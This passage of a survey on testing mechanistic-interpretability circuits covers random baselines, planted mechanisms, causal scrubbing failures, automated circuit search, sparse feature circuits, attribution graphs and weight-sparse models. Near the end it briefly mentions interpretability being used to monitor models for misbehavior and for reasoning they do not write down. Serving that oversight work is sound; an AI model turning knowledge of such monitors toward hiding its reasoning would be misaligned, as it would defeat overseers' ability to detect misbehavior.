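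A circuit can also look better than random because researchers chose and tested it on the same prompts. To prevent this, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) chose heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another, alongside matched random heads. The chosen heads in GPT-2 small and DistilGPT2 still had a distinct effect.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which a standard brain-imaging analysis found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper calls Shi and colleagues' work the closest existing version of the testing it recommends, but also recommends running interpretability methods on networks with randomized weights. This control tests whether a method would report a convincing circuit even where training had created no mechanism to find, whereas random circuits test whether a particular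 set of parts is better than others in the same model.

### Different circuits for the same behavior

A circuit that outperforms every random alternative may not be the only good one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence, found in five Pythia models. The researchers searched separately on groups of tokens that ranged from rare to common, and found circuits with different edges. Yet circuits found on one group of tokens generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most groups alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

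The greater-than circuit varies in a similar way. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) ran an automated search on GPT-2 small 330 times with different settings. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, so the searches consistently selected from the same small part of the model. But only seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, and about half of the 464 appeared in fewer than 10%.

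## Tests on models whose mechanism is known in advance

The 330 searches for a greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small returned many different circuits. Nobody can say which is right, because nobody knows independently how the model does the task. For the same reason, when a circuit scores badly on any test described so far, the fault may lie with the circuit or with the test. To tell which, researchers build a known computation, called a planted mechanism, into a model. A good test should accept this mechanism and reject others. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) compare working without such models to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape.

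### Programs compiled into weights

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation on each position separately becomes an MLP, and an operation that gathers information from other positions becomes an attention head. This program computes the proportion of letters so far that are "x", the same task as in one of the compiled models that Miller and colleagues used:

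```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0. The second selects the current and earlier positions, and the third averages the marks over them. On the input "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The first line compiles to one MLP, and the other two together compile to one attention head.

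Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. In this model, 12 of the 14 dimensions hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the answer. Trained networks separate variables much less neatly, so Lindner and colleagues tried to make the compiled models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The counting model still worked with six. A model that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs no longer matched those of the original. It seemed to have learned a different way to encode each number's target position. Training had changed the mechanism, so the program no longer described the model exactly.

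### Networks trained to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained new networks while enforcing the intended mechanism throughout. Their collection has 86 small transformers, of which 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified IOI circuit. The researchers first assign each part of the intended circuit to a part of the network. Training then has three goals:

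1. The network gives the right output on ordinary inputs.
2. If a part assigned to the circuit receives its activation from another input, the output changes exactly as the intended circuit predicts.
3. If a part outside the circuit receives its activation from another input, the output stays the same.

An earlier method trained networks for only the first two goals, so parts outside the circuit could also take part in the computation. For example, one outside part could add a quantity and another could subtract it. They would cancel out in normal runs and when researchers swapped only the circuit's activations, but swapping either part alone would change the output. Gupta and colleagues found that parts outside the circuit often affected the output under the earlier method but had little effect under theirs.

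Gupta and colleagues trained their main networks until the second and third goals held on every validation example. Mean ablation also supported the planted circuits, but under zero ablation some parts outside the circuit mattered. The training method allows this because a part whose output never varies can satisfy the third goal while supplying a constant the network needs. They say the zero-ablation result may mean the planted circuits are not entirely true, though it also fits the common view that zero ablation is unreliable.

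Planting a circuit this way doesn't always work. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the same training to 30 more compiled models and kept only the eight that passed its check.

### Causal scrubbing on known graphs

*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) uses even simpler test cases: small graphs of arithmetic and logical operations. Causal scrubbing applies to any computational graph, so a false hypothesis that passes on one of these graphs shows that the method has a weakness, but not how often that weakness matters in trained networks.

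One graph added four digits in the order ((x₀ + x₁) + x₂) + x₃. The researchers tested 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order of the digits. The true order had a scrubbed loss of 0, and so did the order that only swapped x₀ and x₁, which changes none of the sums. The other hypotheses had higher losses the more intermediate sums they got wrong. Under a hypothesis that the first node adds x₃ and x₂, for example, scrubbing may replace that node's value with its value on another input with the same x₃ + x₂. Since the node actually adds x₀ and x₁, the replacement usually makes the total wrong.

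Causal scrubbing thus recognized the true hypothesis and graded the wrong ones sensibly. It failed on a graph that adds a list of numbers and then wrongly adds 2. The last number in each list is 1 or −1, with equal probability. The false hypothesis is that the graph ignores this number, so scrubbing may take it from another list. If the other numbers are 4, 9 and 6, there are four equally likely cases:

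| Last number in the list | Last number swapped in | Right answer | Scrubbed output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 18 | 22 | 4 |

The intact graph is always wrong by 2. The scrubbed graph is also wrong by 2 on average, because the improvement in the third case offsets the harm in the fourth. The false hypothesis therefore recovers 100% of the loss.

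Using squared error as the loss would have exposed this error, because the average rises from 4 to 6. Squaring gives the large mistake more weight. But it doesn't help in Scheurer and colleagues' other example, where every error is 0 or 1. The right answer there is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, and the graph returns the first bit. The false hypothesis that it returns the second bit leaves the average error at 0.5.

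Such cancellation is possible only if the model makes errors that a swap can remove. If the loss is zero on every input, no swap can lower it, and any harm will show up in the average. Scheurer and colleagues therefore advise caution with models that do poorly on a task, and recommend checking the loss on individual examples. The advice applies to language models in general, since even a very good one can't predict ordinary text perfectly.

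### A hypothesis too vague to fail

In the second failure, the hypothesis is correct but not detailed enough. Scheurer and colleagues built a graph that tests whether 1/x₀ is less than 1/x₁, and hypothesized that it tests whether x₀ is greater than x₁. The two tests always give the same answer on digits from 1 to 9, so the hypothesis had a scrubbed loss of 0 even though it leaves out the division. On other inputs the answers can differ. If x₀ is 2 and x₁ is −1, x₀ is greater, but 1/2 is not less than −1. Scheurer and colleagues warn that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

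Some researchers concluded that causal scrubbing can't distinguish between hypotheses that give the same outputs on the test data, such as quicksort and mergesort, two algorithms for sorting a list. Shlegeris replied that this isn't true in general. A hypothesis with a single node that sorts the list will pass whichever algorithm the model uses. But a hypothesis that divides quicksort into steps and assigns them to parts of the model will fail on a model that uses mergesort.

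Suppose a model sorts lists by mergesort, but a hypothesis says it uses quicksort. On the list 3, 1, 4, 2, quicksort can begin by collecting the numbers smaller than the first one, here 1 and 2. Mergesort begins by sorting each half of the list, which gives 1, 3 and 2, 4. The hypothesis claims that some part of the model holds the numbers smaller than the first. These are also 1 and 2 for the list 3, 2, 5, 1, so the hypothesis permits replacing that part's value with its value from the second list. If the part holds the sorted first half instead, the swap replaces 1, 3 with 2, 3. The model then merges 2, 3 with 2, 4 and outputs 2, 2, 3, 4 instead of 1, 2, 3, 4.

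A contributor to the original post agreed that more specific hypotheses solve the problem. The post's point was that researchers can easily overlook the problem when a task has an obvious algorithm, because they may assume that a good score confirms that algorithm.

### Automated search

Finding a circuit by hand takes many patching experiments. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automates them with an algorithm called ACDC. ACDC starts with the whole model and works back from the output, testing one edge at a time. It replaces the edge's activation with one from an altered prompt and measures how much further this moves the output probabilities from the intact model's. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. On the greater-than task, it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and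 researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

ACDC selects edges for faithfulness, but a faithful circuit may not be the true one. Conmy and colleagues compared its results with circuits from earlier studies, but noted that those circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones. ACDC also tended to miss the negative heads in the IOI circuit, because removing a head that lowers the right answer's score looks like an improvement. On compiled models, it recovered the circuits perfectly with zero ablation but poorly when activations were replaced with those from other inputs. Miller and colleagues later traced this discrepancy to the choice of reference circuit.

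*CircuitKIT* (2026) reports a faithful circuit that looks very different from the published one. One search method found 15 parts of GPT-2 small that did the IOI task with a faithfulness of 1.00 under zero ablation. None was among the attention heads on the paper's standard list for this task. Twelve were MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left running and didn't count as part of their circuit, so the two lists partly describe different things. Because the mechanism in GPT-2 small wasn't planted, it is hard to tell whether the lists also describe different mechanisms.

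Gupta and colleagues used 16 of their planted models to compare five search methods. ACDC and the faster EAP-IG did best. EAP-IG refines edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once instead of swapping each one. EAP-IG averages the gradients over several steps between the original and altered inputs. Plain EAP did poorly, but how the models were made may explain some of this. Their gradients were unusually small, possibly because the researchers had trained them to perfect scores.

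### When faithfulness prefers the wrong circuit

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the more faithful of two equal-sized circuits is also the better one. They used ten InterpBench models and four tasks for which researchers had found circuits by hand in trained models: IOI, greater-than, docstring and acronym completion.

They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by comparing its output probabilities with the model's. They then ran the circuit with resampling ablation on 100 other prompts and counted how often it gave the model's answer (or, for greater-than, any valid year). They called a pair of circuits misranked if the one scored as more faithful did worse on the second measure.

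Four search methods, including ACDC and EAP-IG, produced 1,680 circuits. These are the shares of misranked pairs, with both circuits in a pair coming from the same method:

| Ablation used for faithfulness | Trained models | Planted mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Mean | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zero | 41.2% | 28.9% |

Under resampling, most of these mistakes were small. In the trained models, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse by only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average, depending on the search method. With 100 test prompts, that is one or two prompts, so many of the pairs were close to ties. Errors under zero ablation could be much larger. In one planted model, Geng and colleagues made new circuits by replacing some of the planted circuit's edges. Under zero ablation, the altered circuit scored better than the planted one in 72% of comparisons,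 and in those cases it matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the fact that ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it, which affects some circuits more than others. They call this context distortion. They selected 100 misranked pairs and restored the intact model's activations on some of the edges outside the circuits, trying up to 50 sets of edges per pair. In 96 pairs, restoring one of these sets reversed the ranking, and the reversal also held on new prompts. This supports their explanation, but with so many sets tried the evidence is weaker, and the restored activations may carry information that neither circuit could compute.

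The study doesn't measure whether the planted mechanism scores higher on faithfulness than other circuits do. Its second measure also tests the circuit's outputs under ablation, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the outputs without being the actual mechanism. But some results do bear on the question. In one planted model, EAP-IG found 30 different circuits that averaged 100.00% agreement with the model's answers, while the planted circuit of the same size scored 97.78%. All 30 therefore reproduced the answers better than the planted circuit did, and none can be identical to it.

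The circuits that EAP-IG found may still include every edge that matters to the mechanism and differ from the planted circuits only in the others. This is possible because Geng and colleagues had to include every outgoing edge of each part in the planted circuits to run them in an edge-based test. In another of the models, this turned 30 edges into 587. But a perfect score is not enough to identify the planted set of edges, even in a small model built to have one known mechanism.

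### The MIB benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) set up a standard comparison of search methods in *MIB*. It covers IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about object colors, and school science questions, in four trained models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. They also trained a fifth model with a planted IOI circuit.

For the trained models, each search method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. The benchmark then measures faithfulness f at each size, where 0 is the fully ablated model and 1 is the intact one. If k is the proportion of edges kept, the two scores are

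CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk.

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better. It can exceed 1 when a circuit outperforms the full model, and circuits found by EAP-IG reached 3.20 on IOI in Gemma-2-2B. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's performance is from the model's in either direction, so 0 is perfect and a circuit that outperforms the model scores worse than one that matches it. CMD is the better measure when the goal is to explain what the model does.

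For the planted model, the benchmark instead checks whether a method ranks the true edges above the others. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one.

| Search method | Planted IOI circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | IOI in GPT-2 small (CMD, lower is better) | IOI in Qwen2.5-0.5B (CMD, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
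| Swapping each edge separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG (averaging over inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG (averaging over activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Swapping each edge separately gave the best CMD in GPT-2 small, but ranked the planted edges worse than random. Using mean ablation with EAP slightly improved its ranking of the planted edges, but made its circuits in GPT-2 much less faithful. These results show that a method's faithfulness in one model is a poor guide to whether it will find the true circuit in another. They don't show that a highly faithful circuit was wrong, because faithfulness and recovery of the planted edges were measured in different models. Mueller and colleagues suggest that separate swaps ranked the planted edges badly because the method is slow, so they had to use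 fewer examples, and because the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many.

The way CMD averages over circuit sizes also makes it less informative about small circuits. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with 1% of the edges and everything with 2% or more, it would score between 0.01 and 0.02, as good as the best results in the table. Random circuits score about 0.75 because they recover almost nothing even with half of the edges.

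*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the benchmark in which three teams submitted eight circuit-finding methods. One team averaged the edge scores from several methods. Another discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples of prompts. On IOI in GPT-2 small and Qwen, where earlier methods had left little room for improvement, the second team's method only equalled the best earlier CMD, and the first team's came within 0.01 of it. The first team raised the best CPR on this task from 2.30 to 2.43 in GPT-2 small and from 1.63 to 1.88 in Qwen. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, the second team's method had a CMD of 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. The published results include no scores for the new methods on the planted circuit, so they don't show whether any of them is better at recovering a known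 mechanism.

### From planted models to trained ones

Lindner and colleagues regard passing tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement, since a method could pass by exploiting the models' tidy structure. Gupta and colleagues similarly argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in InterpBench's small models won't find it in a large language model. But a failure isn't always conclusive either. The small gradients in the InterpBench models may put EAP at a disadvantage it wouldn't have elsewhere, and Lindner and colleagues point out that some methods might depend on features that only trained models have.

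Planted models also lack many of the features that make trained models difficult, so a test that works on planted models may never have been tried on those features. Each InterpBench model does one task, while a language model uses the same parts for many. RASP programs can't describe parts that only make some tokens more or less likely, as the name movers and negative name movers do. InterpBench training penalizes any influence from outside the circuit, so it discourages the backups and partial contributions that complicated the tests of the IOI circuit.

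Rankings of search methods on models with known mechanisms may not hold for other models. ACDC and EAP-IG were statistically indistinguishable on InterpBench. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that, in models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits for copying a repeated sequence kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2–15%. The paper explains that EAP-IG ranks edges independently, so the top-ranked ones may not connect into a working circuit. The comparison used circuit sizes that suited ACDC, and EAP-IG might do better with more edges.

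Researchers have begun to plant mechanisms in real language models instead. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) does this by adding small modules to an existing model and fine-tuning them. Training examples of one chosen behavior can update only a reserved group of units in these modules, so any circuit the modules learn for that behavior must lie within the group. The researchers check this by ablating the group on new prompts. They don't know which units in the group produce the behavior, and some may suppress it. The whole group can therefore fail a sufficiency test that a smaller set within it passes.

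## Circuits in models rebuilt or trained to be easier to read

A planted mechanism gives researchers a known answer, but only in a model altered to contain it. Researchers can also make circuits easier to check by changing what they consist of. An attention head or MLP layer usually performs many unrelated functions, so a correct list of heads may explain little about how they produce a behavior. Some researchers have redescribed trained models in smaller units, and others have trained models to have small circuits. Both groups kept the terms "faithfulness" and "completeness" but changed what the scores measure.

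### Sparse feature circuits

The obvious smaller unit is a single neuron, but neurons also tend to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried to undo this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

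x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)·vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each direction vᵢ is a feature, fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is on input x (zero for most features), and b is a constant. The error term ε(x) is the part of the activation that the autoencoder does not reproduce. Marks and colleagues treated both features and error terms as nodes. They estimated each node's effect from gradients, much as EAP-IG does for edges, and kept the nodes whose estimated effects were above a threshold.

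They tested the method on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" needs "does" and not "do". If m is the average preference for the right verb, their two scores for a circuit C in a model M are

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the preference when everything outside the circuit is mean-ablated, and m(∅) is the preference when everything is mean-ablated. M∖C is the model without the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

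This completeness score measures how well the model does the task without the circuit. The 2022 criterion removes different sets of parts K from both the circuit and the model, but this score covers only the case where K is the whole circuit.

An invented example shows what the newer score can miss. Suppose a first step S feeds two paths, either of which is enough for the right answer. The logit difference is 4 when the model succeeds and 0 when it fails. A researcher finds S and path 1 but not path 2:

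| Test | Parts left running | Logit difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | S and path 1 | 4 | 1 (perfect) |
| Completeness, Marks and colleagues | Path 2 without S | 0 | 0 (perfect) |
| Completeness, 2022, with K = path 1 | Circuit: S only. Model: S and path 2 | 0 and 4 | Gap of 4 (worst possible) |

Removing the circuit also removes S, which path 2 needs, so the model fails. The newer score therefore does not show that half of the mechanism is missing from the circuit.

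### Small circuits and readable circuits

Marks and colleagues found that about 100 feature nodes accounted for most of Pythia's performance on subject-verb agreement, and about 500 for most of Gemma's. When they used neurons instead, accounting for half the performance took roughly 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. Removing only a few feature nodes eliminated the models' performance, while doing the same with neurons meant removing hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

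The comparison is biased in favor of the features because an error term can carry a lot of information in one node, and nobody can read what it contains. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the models and limited how faithful any circuit could be. Marks and colleagues also left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation, because early nodes respond to specific words and the test sentences used different words. The scores therefore provide little evidence about how the circuit first picks up information from the sentence.

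The circuits that the researchers interpreted by hand were much less faithful than the best ones. To keep the number of nodes manageable, they chose circuits of 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, each with a faithfulness of 0.21. In both circuits, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others carry this information past the intervening clause. This account is plausible and detailed, but the circuits recover only about a fifth of the performance.

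Marks and colleagues also used features to improve a classifier meant to identify people's professions, which had been trained on data in which gender always predicted profession. A person judged which features were irrelevant to the task, and ablating those features made the classifier generalize better. This requires only that the labels on the chosen features are roughly right, not that the circuit is complete.

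### Reading a circuit from a replacement model

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built substitutes for much of an 18-layer language model and of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Each substitute replaces the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from their inputs using a small number of active features. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. The largest version for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which were limited to cases where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence.

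To study one prompt, they correct the substitute in two ways:

1. They fix the attention patterns and the normalization at their values in the original run.
2. At each layer and position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's.

The corrected substitute gives exactly the original output by construction, so the match isn't evidence that it works the same way as the original. An attribution graph shows the substitute's computation, with active features, input tokens, error terms and outputs as nodes. An error node influences later nodes but has no inputs, so the graph can't show where its contribution came from.

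Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on these errors. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens instead of errors, with more weight on the nodes that influence the output most. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the input tokens instead of at errors. On one representative prompt, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. Replacement is lower because errors can enter at each step of a path. If every node got 80% of its input from features and tokens, only 0.8³, or 51%, of the influence through a three-step chain would trace back to the input tokens.

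This is a third meaning of completeness, and it involves no ablation. A graph could score 1 and still misdescribe the model if the transcoder reproduced the MLPs' outputs by a different method.

Graphs also have to be made smaller before people can read them. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. The simplified diagrams in the paper are smaller still. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure whether these diagrams were sufficient, because the diagrams leave out necessary but "boring" parts, such as features that recognize a math problem.

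### Testing the replacement against the original

Because the graph describes a substitute model, Ameisen and colleagues checked its predictions by changing features in the original model. To compute 36 + 59, Haiku appears to use one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as expected if the pathways are separate. The 8 is also the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the graph did not predict the exact answer.

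Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much ablating the earlier feature changed the later one, which is good evidence that the graphs identify many real connections. Predictions became much worse across more layers. One layer after a change, the substitute and the original responded in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but their responses differed increasingly in later layers as the differences compounded, especially in size.

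The method also doesn't explain how the model computes its attention patterns, because it takes them as given. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". The graph traces the predicted "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that an induction head attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". The newer method therefore misses the main step of the best-known small circuit. A later article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series, extends the graphs to show which features determine attention, and calls this a significant improvement that leaves many questions open.

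In a companion paper on Haiku, the researchers estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, so they are not representative of all the prompts tried.

### Models with very few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

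Their nodes are single neurons and single channels (individual entries in the vectors that attention heads and the residual stream use), and their edges are single nonzero weights. For each of 20 tasks with two possible answers, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 (a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer) with everything else mean-ablated. Because the target is a fixed loss, this tests whether the circuit can do the task, not how closely it matches the intact model. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss, and removing them severely impaired performance.

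One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. The first MLP layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One indicates that there is a quotation mark, and the other whether it is single or double.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the answer.

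A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the text and treats a high average as a nested list. This should fail on long lists, because two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 for a single bracket over 10. The intact model did make this mistake, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused errors, as the explanation predicted.

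Gao and colleagues found that an attack based on this circuit also worked on dense models of similar ability. This is their best evidence that the sparse circuits resemble something in ordinary models, although a dense model could have the same weakness for another reason. In a more direct test, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and a dense model's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar experiment on ending a line with a colon had a weaker effect. They describe these results as preliminary.

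The researchers chose circuits that looked simple and spent about a day interpreting each one. Circuits for more complex tasks still contained nodes with several functions. The researchers also say that mean ablation is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require some variant of causal scrubbing, which they did not run.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models one at a time, which is not true of dense models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce or fully explain a frontier model.

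### Shrinking a circuit by further training

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) starts from an ordinary trained model and shrinks the circuit for one behavior. The procedure repeatedly removes the least important edges by replacing their activations with those from an altered prompt. It then trains a small add-on to the model's weights so that the remaining edges reproduce the original outputs. It undoes any cut that lowers task accuracy or worsens prediction of other text by more than a set amount.

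Senthil Kumar applied this method to IOI, subject-verb agreement, induction and docstring completion in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations of task and model, the resulting circuit was smaller than the one EAP-IG found in the unmodified model at similar accuracy, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same search without training gave larger circuits in 29 combinations, so most of the reduction comes from changing the model.

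Removing a condensed circuit did far more damage than removing the same number of random edges. These are the median accuracies:

| Behavior | Intact | Circuit removed | Random edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Induction | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Docstring | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Guessing gives 0.50 on IOI, so the model has little or no ability left on that task. This test removes the whole circuit at once, as Marks and colleagues' completeness score does.

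Small circuits also make it possible to test every subset. A circuit with 13 edges has 2¹³, or 8,192, subsets, so a researcher could run the 2022 completeness test on all of them. Wang and colleagues had to sample subsets because their circuit had 26 heads. Senthil Kumar used the subsets to test minimality, checking whether any smaller set of edges would do the task almost as well. Of the 19 circuits small enough to check, 11 had no such set. Seven others had one to three unnecessary edges, and in the remaining circuit 3 of the 12 edges were enough. This test is stricter than the original minimality criterion, under which the researcher can choose a favorable set of other parts to remove first. But the 19 circuits come from 96 runs, and the largest circuits had nearly 2,000 edges.

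The condensed circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small has 24 heads, including 17 of the 26 in the published circuit. It includes all three name movers. A comparable circuit from the unmodified model has 61 heads, including 25 of the 26. Senthil Kumar describes the smaller circuit as a sufficient part of the published mechanism, not a reconstruction of it.

The evidence that the condensed circuits explain the original model is mixed. Nearly all their edges also appeared in the larger circuits from the unmodified models, so training concentrated the behavior in connections that already mattered. The condensed circuits gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples, and they predicted its errors better than circuits of the same size from the unmodified model. But the add-on had learned to imitate the original outputs, so this agreement is only weak evidence about the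 original model's mechanism.

One experiment suggests that the mechanism changed. Senthil Kumar swapped the information that the S-inhibition heads should carry according to Wang and colleagues' algorithm, and checked whether the answer switched. The answer switched in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit but only 64.5% in the unmodified model. The condensed circuit follows the algorithm more closely than GPT-2 small does, so it is a less accurate picture of how GPT-2 small works.

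### A model with few active neurons

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited activations instead of weights. Their five-layer model, trained on simple children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, but only the eight most active can contribute at any token position. Another language model read texts that activated a sampled neuron, wrote a description of the neuron, and used the description to predict which new texts would activate it. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% expected from guessing.

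Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. The researchers searched for a small set of neurons that could produce this prediction with the other neurons set to zero. They define faithfulness as the circuit's probability for the word divided by the full model's, and completeness as the same ratio with the circuit removed. The ideal scores are 1 and 0, as with Marks and colleagues' measures, but unlike theirs, these ratios don't subtract a fully ablated model's score.

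An 11-neuron circuit had a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2, meaning that the rest of the model still gave "eat" a probability of about 0.2. In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.95, with a median size of 12 neurons. Each of these circuits explains one prediction, while the IOI circuit is supposed to cover a whole class of sentences. These circuits contain only MLP neurons, so they leave out what the attention heads compute, as attribution graphs largely do.

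Korznikov and colleagues see the model mainly as a way to test other methods, because its true units are known. They trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer and compared the directions these learned with the directions the neurons write. The average cosine similarity between each neuron's direction and its closest match was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder, where 1 would be perfect. This supports Anthropic's choice of transcoders over autoencoders. It also shows that either method can get the units substantially wrong, even when it has the right number of features and the model does work by adding up a few of them.

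### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding a model's mechanisms. Lindsey wrote that a complete account has proven difficult. The team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved and detecting reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Methods that translate internal activity into text have been more tractable, and Anthropic uses them in some of its monitoring, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

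The announcement is only partly a judgment on circuits, since Lindsey also cites the growing need to investigate misbehavior in current models. But Lindsey was one of the lead researchers on *Circuit Tracing*, and other groups had already made similar decisions. Redwood Research had stopped its interpretability work years earlier, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) described the Google DeepMind team's move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more practical problems.

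In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition and can now understand most neurons even in very large models. If so, they could study a network's own neurons without building a replacement model, and would avoid the error terms that come with one. Even with readable neurons, researchers would still have to show that a particular set of them produces a behavior and includes everything important to it.

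## What passing a test proves

An explanation can be wrong even if its units are readable or it gets a perfect score. Researchers have shown, by proof and by exhaustive search in tiny networks, that incompatible explanations can pass the same test. Tests with stronger guarantees exist, but so far they work only on very small networks.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a mathematical account of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system, such as a neural network. It treats both as sets of variables that researchers can change. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes many interpretability methods in these terms, including path patching, causal scrubbing and sparse autoencoders.

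Their basic experiment is the interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on one input, the base, but replace some activations with those it produces on another input, the source. They make the matching replacement in the algorithm and check whether the algorithm's output predicts the network's new output.

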